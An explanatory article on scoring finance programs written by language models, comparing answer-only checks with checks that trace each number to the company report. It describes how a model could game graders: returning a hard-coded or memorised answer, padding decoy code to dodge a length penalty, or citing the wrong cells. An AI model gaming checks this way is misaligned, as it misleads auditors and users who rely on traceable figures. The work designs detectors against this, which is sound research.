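# Checking that financial programs written by language models take their numbers from the report

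## How a financial question becomes a program, and how the program is scored

Financial question answering means answering a question about a company from the company's own report, usually by calculating a number. Researchers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do this. They often have the model write a short program instead of stating the answer, and a computer then runs the program. Language models make arithmetic mistakes, especially with large numbers, so it helps to have them choose only the figures and the steps.

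The usual way to score a program is to run it and compare its output with a known answer. But a program's output can match the known answer even if the program contains an invented figure, a figure from the wrong row, or nothing except the answer itself. The people who build these systems differ over what else to check, but they seldom argue about it openly, so readers mostly have to infer their views from what they built. Some check only the answer. Others also check that every number in the program comes from the report, and some of them check whether each number is the right one for its place in the calculation.

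### FinQA and TAT-QA

Much of this work goes back to *FINQA*, a dataset from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021). They hired eleven finance professionals through a freelancing site and gave them pages from earnings reports that S&P 500 companies published between 1999 and 2019. Each page had text and at most one table. The annotators wrote 8,281 questions that an analyst might ask. For each question, they also wrote a program that answers it (the reference program) and marked the table rows and sentences that contain the necessary figures (the supporting facts).

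A FinQA program is a list of at most five steps, each of which applies one of ten operations. Six operations work on individual numbers: add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a power, and test whether one number is greater than another. The other four take a whole table row and return its sum, average, maximum or minimum. The numbers an operation works on, called its operands, can come from the report, from an earlier step (#0 is the result of the first step, #1 of the second), or from a few fixed constants used for things like converting billions to millions. About 59% of programs have one step and only 8% have three or more. Nearly half of all operations are divisions, because analysts often use ratios. The table alone is enough to answer 62% of the questions, the text alone is enough for 23%, and the rest need both.

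The other widely used dataset is *TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021), for which about thirty finance students wrote 16,552 questions on 182 reports. Only 42% of the questions call for arithmetic. Most of the others ask for a phrase or figure copied directly from the report, and a few ask for a count. TAT-QA has no reference programs, but for each arithmetic question it gives a derivation, which is the calculation written out, such as (11,386 − 10,353) / 10,353 for the growth of a company's gaming revenue. It also labels a numeric answer with its scale where it has one (thousand, million, billion or percent), and a number earns credit only if both the number and the scale are correct. The official scores, exact match and a measure of overlap called F1, are based only on the answer, so the working is not checked.

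### A question about Garmin

The FinQA paper opens with an example from an annual report of Garmin, the maker of navigation devices. The question asks how the number of shares vested (shares that employees came to own outright) changed from 2005 to 2006, considering the average fair value of options. The report page does not print the number of shares for either year. A sentence gives the total fair value of the shares that vested, $9,413 in 2006 and $8,249 in 2005, and a table gives the average fair value of one option granted, $20.01 and $9.48. Dividing the total by the value of one gives a count, so the reference program is:

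```
divide(9413, 20.01), divide(8249, 9.48), subtract(#0, #1)
```

The first step gives 470.41, the second gives 870.15, and the subtraction gives −399.73, or about 400 fewer shares (probably in thousands). The expected answer uses this method, though an accountant might object to it because shares usually vest some years after the company grants them, at a value from the year of the grant.

Few recent systems write in FinQA's own language. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had models write ordinary Python instead, and the gain was large: Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, answered 64.5% of FinQA's test questions this way, against 40.4% when it reasoned and calculated in prose. In Python the Garmin calculation might look like this:

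```python
def answer():
    vested_value_2006 = 9413
    vested_value_2005 = 8249
    option_value_2006 = 20.01
    option_value_2005 = 9.48
    return (vested_value_2006 / option_value_2006
            - vested_value_2005 / option_value_2005)
```

Every number here is a literal, meaning that the model typed it into the program. A program can instead fetch its numbers from the table when it runs:

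```python
def answer(table):
    value = table["Weighted average fair value of options granted"]
    return 9413 / value["2006"] - 8249 / value["2005"]
```

Two literals survive, because the totals for vested shares sit in a sentence and not in a cell. And then there is this:

```python
def answer():
    return -400
```

This program returns a hard-coded answer and computes nothing. All three versions pass. The first two return −399.73. The third returns −400, which is off by 0.27, or 0.067%, and Program of Thoughts allowed a relative error of 0.1% in its FinQA scoring. A stricter comparison would reject −400 but accept −399.7329, so tightening the tolerance would not reliably catch hard-coded answers.

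Other tests separate some or all of the three. A tracing check tests whether each number that affects the output comes from a cell or sentence of the report, or from a short list of permitted constants; −400 is in neither the report nor the list. A role check tests whether an operand has the right item, period and unit for the question. The same table row gives $7.28, the option value for 2004, and a program that used it in place of $9.48 would pass the tracing check but fail the role check. An altered-report test changes figures in the report, reruns the program and checks whether the output changes as it should.

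### Two scores and their errors

Nearly everyone reports a score from the answer check, which runs the program and compares its output with the dataset's expected answer. In the FinQA paper, Chen and colleagues call the share of questions that pass "execution accuracy".

The expected answer is not always right. FinQA gets it by running the reference program, so an annotator's mistake in the program produces a wrong answer. One question asks how fast a group of Citigroup loans grew when their value went from $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion. The annotator correctly wrote 56.25%, but the reference program divides by 1.6 twice where it should have subtracted first. The dataset stores its output, 0.97656, as the result to match, so a correct program fails. The dataset also stores percentages inconsistently. The stored result is 0.53232 for a question about the make-up of Intel's investments and 96.5517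 for one about the fall in another company's deferred payments, so whoever writes the scoring code has to decide whether 53.2 and 0.532 count as the same answer.

FinQA's second score, program accuracy, evaluates the calculation. The scorer replaces the operands in both the model's program and the reference program with symbols, then tests whether the two are mathematically equivalent. The Garmin program becomes a/b − c/d. A program that computed the 2005 figure before the 2006 figure would still be equivalent, because the order of the two divisions doesn't matter. The program that returns −400 fails because it doesn't contain a, b, c or d.

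Chen and colleagues warn about each score. Execution accuracy tends to overestimate a model, because the model sometimes hits the right answer by chance. Their list of model errors includes an example. The question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares. The company had 762 thousand of these shares at $42 each in 2009 and 713 thousand at $42 each in 2010. The reference program multiplies shares by price for each year and compares the totals. The model's program ignored the price and compared the share counts. Both programs give −6.4% only because the price did not change. The model's program is spurious, meaning that it gives the expected answer on this report by reasoning that would fail on another.

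Program accuracy, by contrast, produces false negatives, because a question can have more than one correct program. In the Intel question, the reference program divides 14,001 by the printed total of 26,302 to find what share of total cash and investments one category made up. A program that added up the table's rows to get the total would also be correct, but it would contain more symbols and so would not match the reference program.

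FinQA measured expert performance by having two outside professionals answer 200 of the questions and write out their steps. They averaged 91.16% on execution accuracy and 87.49% on program accuracy. Ordinary crowd workers scored 50.68% and 48.17%, and the best model in the 2021 paper scored 61.24% and 58.86%. The 3.7-point gap between the experts' two scores must include both wrong programs that happened to give the right answer and correct programs that the annotator did not think of. For people who know accounting, the second kind is probably more common, but we can't confirm this from the two scores alone.

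Since then, papers have reported program accuracy less often, partly because it requires programs in FinQA's own language. Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write Python and reached an execution accuracy of 75.32% on FinQA. They could not use the test set of a conversational offshoot of FinQA, because it accepts only programs in a format that Python does not fit. More recent figures are also mostly execution accuracy. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning*, measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 71.28% on financial tables, or 77.82% with a sketch of the required formula in the prompt. A much smaller model they had trained to use such sketches got 85.51%.

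### The score as a training signal

Researchers devised these scores to grade finished models, but they now also use the answer check at two points in training.

One use of the answer check is to choose examples for a model to imitate. A large "teacher" model writes programs for thousands of questions, researchers discard the programs that fail the check, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the rest. Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026) did this with TAT-QA in *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*. Their teacher, with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), wrote programs for 6,603 training questions, and 5,190 passed. For the other 1,413, they gave the partly trained student five tries each and kept any program whose answer matched; their best student recovered 979. That student, a tenth of the teacher's size,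 reached 87.00% exact match on the test questions, compared with 78.46% for the teacher, so filtering by the answer does produce useful training data. But five tries per question also give the student five chances to match the answer by luck, and the filter can't detect those matches.

The other point is the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model is given no program to copy. It makes several attempts at a question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Financial questions suit this because many have a short numeric answer that simple software can check. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes a classifier built to select only such questions, on the reasoning that a precise reward on a narrow set of tasks is better than a noisy one on a broad set.

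Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Data Value in Finance*, used both methods on one model, which reasons in prose rather than writing programs. They first trained it on about 318,000 worked solutions, after filtering the ones they had generated themselves for correctness. Then they ran reinforcement learning on about 12,000 harder questions with answers shorter than 16 tokens (word fragments). A well-formatted response scored 1 if its answer was correct and 0.5 if it was wrong. This second stage raised accuracy on FinQA from 69.8% to 73.3% and on TAT-QA from 87.0% to 89.3%. For numerical questions, the filter judged the final answer, although they write that it lets through only correct reasoning.

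The reward can go to a component other than the model that writes the program. Khatuya and colleagues left GPT-4, which wrote the code, unchanged. They gave a reward of +1 or −1, depending on the code's output, to a separate component that chooses which worked examples to put in the prompt.

### Who can see the expected answer

A model can hard-code an answer only if it already has the answer, so it matters what information it is given when it writes the program.

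In reinforcement learning, the grader holds the expected answer, and the model normally receives only the report, the question and, after it responds, a score. But FinQA's files store the question, the reference program and its result in one record, so code that carelessly passes the whole record to the model gives it the answer. Some FinQA questions also have yes-or-no answers, and a program that returns "yes" without using the report will often be right.

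Dong and colleagues put TAT-QA's derivation into the teacher model's prompt as a hint. A teacher that sees (11,386 − 10,353) / 10,353 only has to evaluate it to get 9.98%. The prompt tells the teacher to take facts and numbers only from the table and paragraphs, but the filter afterwards tests only whether the program runs and prints the correct answer and scale, so a program that just printed 9.98 would pass. Dong and colleagues do not report how many did. The hint raised the teacher's exact match on the test questions from 69.55% to 78.46%, which shows that the teacher used the derivation. That is not evidence of cheating, because turning the derivation into code produces exactly the program one would want. The student model is trained on the teacher's programs and never sees the derivation.

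Cho and colleagues, who were worried about spurious programs in data that language models generate, avoid the problem by creating the program before the question. Their software assembles a program from randomly chosen operations and table cells, then runs it to get the answer. A language model then phrases a question to fit. Because the software builds the program before the answer exists, there is no expected answer to copy.

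The report may already print the answer. One TAT-QA question asks for the average rate of inflation in 2019. The derivation is (2.9 + 2.9) / 2, so a program that copies either 2.9 from the table passes without averaging. Many financial tables also have a column of percentage changes. An example table in the paper by Khatuya and colleagues shows a business segment growing from $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion and prints 47% beside it. The exact figure is 47.06%, so copying the 47 would narrowly miss a tolerance of 0.1%, but it would match an expected answer that the annotator had rounded. These copied numbers do come from the report, and copying is correct for the many TAT-QA questions that ask only for a printed figure.

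Finally, a model may have memorised the answer or the report. FinQA's questions and answers have been on the public web since 2021, and the company reports for longer, so a newer model may have been trained on both. Such a model could produce Garmin's −399.73, or the $9,413 used to calculate it, without taking it from the page. FinQA's maintainers also publish a second test set with the answers withheld, which guards against memorised answers but not memorised reports.

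## The case for scoring the answer alone

Most people who build these systems check only the answer, and they have good reasons to. A computer can run the program and compare two numbers in a fraction of a second, which matters when a model produces answers by the thousand. Cao and colleagues had their model attempt each of about 12,000 questions four times, so a single pass through the data gave them nearly 50,000 responses to grade. The check also needs only one answer per question from the dataset, so it works for TAT-QA, which has no reference programs, and for models that write Python, FinQA's own language or plain prose. If a fixed rule makes the comparison, the same program always gets the same score.

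Scoring the answer also accepts any correct method. One FinQA question asks for a $945.5 million revolving facility as a percentage of a company's $1.4 billion credit facility. The reference program multiplies 1.4 by 1,000 to convert billions to millions, then divides. A program that divides 945.5 by 1,400 is also correct and gets the same 67.5%, but FinQA's program accuracy counts it as wrong because it has two symbols where the reference program has three. A simple tracing check might reject it too, since the report gives the figure as 1.4, not 1,400.

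The strongest argument is that a model can't match an answer it hasn't seen unless it works the answer out. Most financial answers are numbers with several digits, so guessing rarely succeeds. A crude baseline in the FinQA paper by Chen and colleagues gives some idea of how rarely. It takes the first number from each of the two sentences or table rows whose wording is closest to the question, then divides one by the other. This got 1.01% of the test questions right, or about 12 of 1,147, and in about ten of those the division happened to be the correct calculation. The baseline therefore reached the right number by the wrong calculation only once or twice.

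Chen and colleagues also trained a model to give the answer directly, without a program, and it scored 0.30%, so in 2021 a model had to write a real calculation to score much above zero. That is no longer true. The model that Cao and colleagues trained reasons in prose, without writing a program, and it scored 73.3% on FinQA. A model that good can work out Garmin's −399.73 in its reasoning and then type the result into a program as a literal, so anyone who opens the program to check the calculation will find only the result. This does no harm to someone who just wants the number, but it matters to an analyst who has to show where the number came from or wants to run the program again on next year's report.

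### What the gap between FinQA's two scores measures

FinQANet, the best system in the FinQA paper, scored 61.24% when judged by its answers and 58.86% when judged by its programs. The 2.38-point difference is about 27 test questions on which its answer matched the annotator's but its program was not equivalent. Some of those programs were spurious and some were valid alternatives. Even if all of them were spurious, they would make up only about one in 26 of the system's correct answers.

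The true share is probably lower. The two finance professionals who answered a sample of 200 FinQA questions had a wider gap, 3.7 points, though they presumably understood the calculations. FinQANet's gap is widest, at 4.08 points, on questions whose reference program contains a constant, like the 1,000 in the credit facility question. Those questions are likely to have valid alternative programs, because there are several ways to convert a unit.

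This is weaker evidence that the answer check is enough than it seems, because FinQANet could hardly have hard-coded an answer. Each piece of a FinQANet program has to be a word or number from the question or the retrieved parts of the report, an operation or fixed constant from FinQA's list, or the result of an earlier step. Garmin's −399.73 is none of these, so it could not have appeared in a program as a typed-in number. Chen and colleagues had in effect built a tracing check into the model. They also trained it to reproduce the annotators' programs, which kept it close to the annotators' methods. A model that writes free Python and learns only from whether its answers match has neither restriction. The gap therefore gives a rough ceiling on accidental matches for a system restricted to reported numbers, but it doesn't measure how often an unrestricted model would hard-code an answer.

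### Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation, step by step

Among recent systems, the best case for the answer check comes from Dong and colleagues, who used it to choose a small model's training examples. They first dropped every TAT-QA question that had no derivation, leaving 8,268, and set aside 831 of these for the final test. About four fifths of the questions require arithmetic on figures from the table, or from both the table and the text.

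The teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received each question's derivation and had to write a program that printed an answer and its scale in a fixed format. Dong and colleagues ran each program in an isolated environment and kept the 5,190 (78.6%) that passed the answer check.

Training on these programs raised the exact-match score of the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 46.33% to 84.72% on the test questions. Dong and colleagues then gave the student five attempts at each of the 1,413 questions that the teacher had failed, using more randomness than usual so that the attempts would differ. The best version of the student solved 979 of them, and a version in which training adjusted fewer parts of the model solved 781. A second round of training on the enlarged set raised the best student's score to 87.00%.

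The student thus beat its much larger teacher, which scored 78.46% even with the derivations for the test questions in its prompt. Part of the student's lead reflects its training on the dataset's conventions, which the teacher did not have. The student made 337 fewer errors on the test than it did before training, but only about half of that drop came from cases where the scale was right and the answer wrong. The rest came from wrong scales and from outputs that were missing or wrong in both respects. Still, the student learned to get most of the test questions right from examples that had been checked only for correct answers.

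The paper describes no check on where a program's numbers came from, so the number of hard-coded answers among the 5,190 programs is unknown. A short script that looked for literals missing from the table and paragraphs would give a fair estimate. The test result suggests indirectly that there were not many. A student model trained on programs like `print(9.98)` would tend to write the same kind of program in the test, where it has no derivation to copy from and would have to work out the answer itself instead of having the program calculate it. A 7B model could probably do some of TAT-QA's calculations that way, but a score of 87% would be surprising.

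Luck is a bigger concern in the second round. One question in the dataset asks in which year the value of finished products was higher. If the table covers two years, a program that picks one at random has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. Arithmetic questions, which are the large majority, are much harder to get right by luck. The second round also added only 2.28 points, or about 19 test questions, so Dong and colleagues' result would hold without it.

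### Penalties for printing the answer

Developers can keep scoring the answer and still discourage programs that only print an answer. Jin, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Table-r1* with models of seven and eight billion parameters that answer questions about tables by writing Python. Their four datasets, one of which is about airlines, did not include FinQA or TAT-QA.

Jin and colleagues calculate a program's reward by adding several scores. A program earns up to 1.5 for an answer close to the expected one, 0.75 for code that compiles, 0.75 for correct formatting and 0.45 for comments. It loses up to 0.5 if the code is shorter than a set length. They also heavily penalize code that runs but gives a wrong answer, and give `print(final answer)` as an example.

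The heavy penalty usefully discourages guessing, but it applies only when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model has worked out the Garmin answer in its reasoning, or has memorized it, and writes `print(-399.73)`. The program can score 1.5 for the answer and 0.75 each for compiling and format, which leaves 2.5 even after it loses the full 0.5 for brevity. A program that takes its figures from the report but misreads one can score at most 1.95 for compiling, format and comments, plus any credit for a near miss, minus the heavy penalty.

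That leaves the length penalty, which is easy to avoid:

```python
def answer():
    # Value of the shares vested, divided by the value of one option
    shares_2006 = 9413 / 20.01
    shares_2005 = 8249 / 9.48
    # Change from 2005 to 2006
    change = -399.73
    return change
```

This program is long enough to look like a calculation and has comments, but it never uses the two divisions, so a program's length doesn't show where its answer came from. `print(9413 / 20.01 - 8249 / 9.48)` is a complete and correct solution in one line. Most of FinQA's reference programs have a single step, so a penalty for short code there would often fall on programs that take their numbers from the report.

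Jin and colleagues show the model only the first ten rows of a table but run its program on the whole table. They did this to save space, but it probably does more to prevent hard-coding than their two penalties, because a model can't print the total of a column it can't see in full and has to write code that fetches the numbers. FinQA's tables have 6.4 rows on average, so a ten-row limit would hide nothing in a typical one, but a lower limit could. Jin and colleagues did not measure the effect of either penalty separately, only that of reinforcement learning as a whole, which added between 4.1 and 6.6 points for the model based on Qwen.

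### What financial models earn reward for

Recent financial models trained by reinforcement learning mostly reason in prose, so their operands appear in written text rather than as literals in code. Their basic rewards are similar, giving some credit for format, usually for putting the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, and some for a correct answer. *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), *DianJin-R1* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *FinWorld* (2025), an open-source platform for financial AI, use only these two parts. *Fin-o1* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds two more. The table compares these models with two from 2026.

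| Work | Questions used in reinforcement learning | What judges the answer | What else earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Financial questions with a definite answer | Qwen2.5-Max, a large language model | Format |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4,096 Chinese multiple-choice exam questions | Exact match | Format |
| Qian and colleagues | 1,500 questions from a set built on FinQA, TAT-QA and five other datasets | GPT-4o | Format, sound reasoning, correct answers on long documents |
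| Cao and colleagues | About 12,000 hard questions with short answers | CompassVerifier-7B, a small model trained to judge answers | Format |
| *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* | Hard questions in one experiment, easily checked ones in another | The language model GLM-5.2 in the first, fixed rules in the second | Nothing |

None of the five tests the operands separately. DianJin-R1 is a partial exception to the comparison, because Zhu and colleagues used FinQA only for worked examples and ran reinforcement learning on exam questions whose answer is a letter. They plan to add FinQA to the reinforcement learning later.

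In most of these projects a language model judges the answer, which gives up some of the simplicity that made the answer check attractive. Liu and colleagues explain that a strict rule would reject 13.12% when the expected answer is 13.1%, and "$46.18 billion" when it is 46184055450.1. Language-model judges can be accurate, and the one Liu and colleagues used to filter their training examples was right 99.6% of the time. They then had it rate the reasoning in those examples on seven criteria, such as coherence and relevance to the task, but none was whether the figures came from the source.

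Cao and colleagues compared a rule with a judge, using training questions whose answers were a single token long. FinQA accuracy rose from 69.8% to 72.1% with the rule and to 75.0% with the judge. The same judge also graded the test, so some of its advantage may come from the model learning what that judge accepts. That can't explain the gain with the rule. This gain also supports checking the answer alone, because the model improved at FinQA even though one-token answers are the easiest to guess. However, when Cao and colleagues applied the rule to a model that had not first been trained on their worked solutions, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 71.3% on FinQA and from 87.1% to 82.9% on TAT-QA.

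One paper credits part of its success on numerical questions to a reward "targeting reasoning steps", but the reward formula contains only the tags and the final answer, so any effect on the reasoning is indirect.

The training method gives unusual weight to rare successes. All five projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at a question and learns from how they compare. In the version that Liu and colleagues write out, an attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose there are eight attempts, each with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. If seven are correct, each of those scores 0.38, but if only one is correct, it scores 2.65, so training reinforces that attempt about seven times as strongly.

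That is sensible if the lone success was a real solution. But Cao and colleagues selected questions that their model got wrong more than half the time, and one experiment in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* kept only questions with at least three failures in four attempts. Lone matches are common on such questions, and the model can't solve them reliably, so more of the matches will be accidents. None of these papers estimates how many. The experiment on hard questions raised the model's score by 0.4 points, or three questions out of 778.

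Qian and colleagues come closest to checking more than the answer. GPT-4o gives their model one point for a correct answer and another for correct reasoning. They added the second point partly to discourage shortcuts. A judge that reads the reasoning might well notice an invented figure, but the reward doesn't require it to look each figure up in the report. FinQA accuracy rose from 71.78% to 73.03% with this reward and GRPO, and to 72.05% with a reward for the answer alone and an older training method. It is hard to tell whether the extra point helped, because the two setups differ in both reward and training method, and their results differ by about 11 questions.

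Elsewhere in finance, some rewards do depend on inputs. The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2025) describes a model rewarded partly for passing the right values to its tools, though in simulated business conversations rather than questions about a report. *FormaFin* (2026), which is about limits written into loan contracts, tried a reward that is zero when a formula fails a check against a list of parameters.

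Researchers still grade finished models on FinQA by the number alone. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) does this, but on another dataset, FinRank, it counts an answer only if it is correct and the model cites at least one supporting passage. FinQA could be scored similarly, because in 2021 its annotators marked the supporting rows and sentences for every question.

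## The case for tracing every number to the report

An auditor who doubts a figure in an analyst's note will try to trace it to the company's accounts. For Garmin's −399.73, this takes a minute or two if the program is `9413 / 20.01 - 8249 / 9.48`, because all four numbers are on the report page and the auditor can redo the arithmetic. If the program just returns −400, the auditor has nothing to look up. A tracing check would reject that program even though its output passes the answer check, because whoever vouches for the number needs to know where it came from.

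Chen and colleagues gave a similar reason for publishing FinQA's reference programs. They thought financial applications need more explainability and transparency than most. Agand (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, goes further, claiming that 99% accuracy "yields 0% operational trust". That is an exaggeration, since people rely on plenty of tools that are wrong one time in a hundred. But if nobody can tell which answers are wrong, someone has to check them all, and looking up a few cited cells is much quicker than working out each answer from scratch.

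Some recent work makes tracing part of the evaluation. The grading instructions for *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on company filings, count an answer as incorrect if it contains any number without a clear source in the supplied text. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) measures how much of a system's evidence has an unbroken chain of references from the company to the source page.

A model can give the right answer but cite the wrong source for its numbers. In *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 96 one-step FinQA questions twice each. For every operand, the model had to point to a table cell or a passage of text and quote it. Of the 192 calculations, 170 gave the expected answer. In 27 of those 170, or about one in six, the cited places did not support the calculation, although the necessary figures were elsewhere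 on the page. A check of the answer alone passes all 27, while a rule that looks for each quoted number at the cited place rejects them all. The model may have read the right cell and then miscounted the rows, but an auditor who followed the citation would still have ended up in the wrong place. The count of 27 depends on labels from an unblinded review that humans have not fully confirmed.

Developers can enforce tracing by limiting what the model can write, having the program fetch its numbers from the report, or checking the program after it is written.

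### Letting the model write only reported numbers

FinQANet limits what its programs can contain. Its first component turns each table row into a sentence, scores every row and sentence for relevance to the question, and passes on the three highest-scoring facts. A second component writes the program one token at a time, choosing only from operations, constants, earlier results, and the words and numbers in those facts and the question.

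Each entry has a vector, and so does the current state, which consists of the text and the program so far. The model scores each entry by comparing its vector with the state's, then turns the scores into probabilities. In simplified notation, w = softmax(H′ · c), where H′ holds one vector per entry, c is the state's vector, and w holds the probabilities. Software also masks any entry that would break the grammar, such as a closing bracket directly after the name of an operation.

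For Garmin, the model would pick `divide`, then 9413 from the sentence on vested shares, then 20.01 from the table row. When the step ends, the model updates the vector for #0 to represent the step's result, so a later subtraction can refer to it.

The restriction keeps out −399.73, but it doesn't help the model choose the right number from the list. For example, FinQANet answered two questions wrongly with programs whose numbers all came from the report. Asked for the net change in a water company's tax positions in 2014, it subtracted a 2014 figure from a 2013 figure in a row with almost the same name. Asked what Kellogg's operating profit would be if it grew at the same pace as the year before, it divided the latest profit, 2,098, by itself and so found no growth.

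The second example also shows why the question has to count as a source. If an analyst asks what interest would cost at 6%, the program needs a 6, which may not appear in the report.

A drawback of the closed list is that the program can't use a figure that the first component missed. The three retrieved facts covered 89.66% of the facts needed to answer the questions. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct facts by hand, accuracy rose from 61.24% to 70.00%.

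Restricting a current language model this way would be harder. These models write a number a few digits at a time, so at each step the developer would have to block every continuation that doesn't lead to a number on the page. That requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which companies that sell access to large models often don't give developers.

### Reading cells by row and column

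The developer can instead have the program take the table as its input. Jin and colleagues write the resulting answer as a′ = E(p, t), where E is the software that runs program p on table t. If the program contains only literals, the answer depends only on p.

A table read also shows exactly which cell a number came from, which a literal often doesn't. Garmin's table gives the expected life of an option as 6.3 years in 2006, 2005 and 2004, so a reader who sees a literal 6.3 in the program can't tell which year's figure the model used. `table["Expected life"]["2005"]` specifies the 2005 figure. An analyst can also run the program again on next year's report, provided the row keeps its name.

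This works less well when a table has nested headings, as many financial tables do. Jin and colleagues used the same models to compare programs with plain-text answers. On WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of simple tables, GPT-4o scored 74.3% with programs and 63.2% with text. On HiTab, whose tables have several levels of headings, it scored 76.4% with programs and 82.4% with text. When they reviewed a smaller model's mistakes, they found that HiTab's headings caused many of the errors in fetching values. They also trained their own models to write code that converts one table layout into another, which alone added 1.5 to 3.6 points on four datasets. FinQA understates the problem because Chen and colleagues left out tables with complex nested structures and merged double headings into one.

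Table reads also can't retrieve numbers that appear in sentences, and more than a third of FinQA's questions need at least one. Agand converts the whole report, including the text, into a ledger of facts before anyone asks a question. Ordinary code reads the tables and uses the indentation to give each row a full path, such as Assets > Current Assets > Inventory. A language model reads the prose and must quote the words each number came from. Software then searches the passage for an exact match to the quotation, then for the number on its own, and finally for any stretch of text that shares more than 55% of the quoted words. If all three searches fail, Agand excludes the number from every later calculation.

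The last search looks too lenient. Suppose a report contains "revenue was $615 million in 2022" and the model swaps two digits, quoting "revenue was $651 million in 2022". Five of the six words, or 83%, still match. Agand refines the match by comparing characters, but does not describe requiring the number to match.

Even with a perfect ledger, a program can fetch the right cells and then not use them in its answer. A reward in *ReasonTabQA* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tables, can miss this. It searches the program's text for the locations of the tables the program opens and compares them with the correct ones. The search finds a location anywhere in the code, so a program that opened the right table and then returned a typed-in answer would get full marks on this part of the reward.

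### Checking a finished program

A better check starts from the output and works backwards. The pseudocode below does this for a program without loops or branches:

```
trace(program, report, constants):
    index = every number in the report, with its location
    found = empty list
    todo  = [the expression that the program returns]

    while todo is not empty:
        item = take one from todo
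        if item is a variable:    add the expression assigned to it to todo
        if item is an operation:  add its operands to todo
        if item is a table read:  add the cell to found
        if item is a literal:
            if index has a match:       add the location to found
            else if not in constants:   FAIL (no source)

    PASS if found has at least one entry, otherwise FAIL
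```

Take the Garmin program that types in all four figures. It returns a subtraction, so the checker moves on to the two divisions, then to the four variables and finally to the four literals. It finds 9413 and 8249 in the sentence on vested shares, and 20.01 and 9.48 in the table. The program passes, and the auditor gets a list of four locations. The version that fetches the option values from the table leads to the same four places. `return -400` leads straight to a literal that has no match and is not a permitted constant, so it fails. (Python's parser treats −400 as a minus sign applied to 400, and the checker should put the two back together before it looks for a match.)

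This version is more deceptive:

```python
def answer(table):
    value = table["Weighted average fair value of options granted"]
    shares_2006 = 9413 / value["2006"]
    shares_2005 = 8249 / value["2005"]
    change = -399.73
    return change
```

The checker traces `change` to −399.73 and fails the program there. It never reaches the divisions because the returned value does not depend on them.

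A simpler checker could collect every literal in the code, whether or not it affects the answer. It would also catch −399.73, but it misjudges other programs. The table compares the trace with this checker and with one that only tests whether the program opens the report's table. The comparison assumes that 3 is a permitted constant.

| Program | Opens the table? | Every literal sourced or permitted? | Trace from the output |
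|---|---|---|---|
| Types in all four Garmin figures and calculates | No | Yes | Pass |
| Reads two figures, types in two and calculates | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Returns −400 | No | No | Fail |
| Reads the cells, then returns −399.73 | Yes | No | Fail |
| Reads the cells, then returns 3, for a question whose answer is 3 | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| Calculates correctly but leaves an unused tax rate of 0.21 in the code | Yes | No | Pass |

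The program that returns 3 shows why the trace has to find at least one reported number. Every literal in the program is acceptable, but its output doesn't depend on any of the reported numbers.

Real Python programs need more careful checking. If a program returns "yes" when one figure exceeds another, the checker has to trace the figures in the comparison as well as the returned word. Loops are hard to trace by reading the code, so it is easier to attach a source label to each number and track the labels as the program runs. Python can also make numbers from text, as in `float("-399" + ".73")`, or from the length of a string. A checker should treat these numbers as literals too, or refuse them.

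Xu and colleagues avoid all of this by not running code that a model wrote. Their model supplies two operands and an operation, and a small fixed program adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides. This is enough for the 59% of FinQA's reference programs that have one step, except the few that use a different operation.

### When two numbers count as the same

The hardest line of the pseudocode is the search for a match, because a report may print 9,413, 5% and $1.4 billion where a program has 9413, 0.05 and 1400. Negative numbers vary most, because accountants put them in brackets. Some cells in FinQA's tables show the same negative number with a minus sign and again in brackets, as in "-30275 ( 30275 )", so a carelessly written parser reads two numbers of opposite sign.

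A matching rule that is too strict rejects good programs. Xu and colleagues first required the model's quotation to match the report exactly, which rejected 33 of the 153 calculations whose sources were sound. They then required only that the number, with its sign, appear at the cited place, ignoring commas and reading brackets as a minus sign. The new rule recovered 31 of the 33 and accepted no more calculations with unsound sources, except one that the reviewers had found ambiguous. The two it still rejected answered the same question, where the report shows a benefit as a negative number and the calculation correctly uses it as a positive one.

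Ignoring signs would fix those two, but it causes other errors. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 540 questions about filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, using a check on copied numbers that ignores the sign. Of the 350 statements it passed that gave the direction of a change, 20 had the direction wrong. A separate check on what the numbers referred to caught all 20.

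The same check accepts a number that is too large or too small by a factor of a thousand, a million or a billion. One agent, Claude Opus 5.5, read a column in dollars as if it were in thousands and turned $542 into "$0.54 million", which passed. Zhu and colleagues designed the check this way because they count a wrong scale as an error of meaning and test for it separately. A developer who used only the first check would miss the error. The scoring code of Cho and colleagues would have a similar problem if someone reused it for tracing. It deletes words such as "million" before comparing two answers, so $1.4 billion would count as a source for 1.4 million.

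It is safer to store every reported number with its scale and convert it to single dollars or shares. The index then holds 1.4 billion as 1,400,000,000, and a literal 1400 matches it if the program works in millions. *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long written answers, similarly treats 3 million, 3,000 thousands and 3,000,000 as equal.

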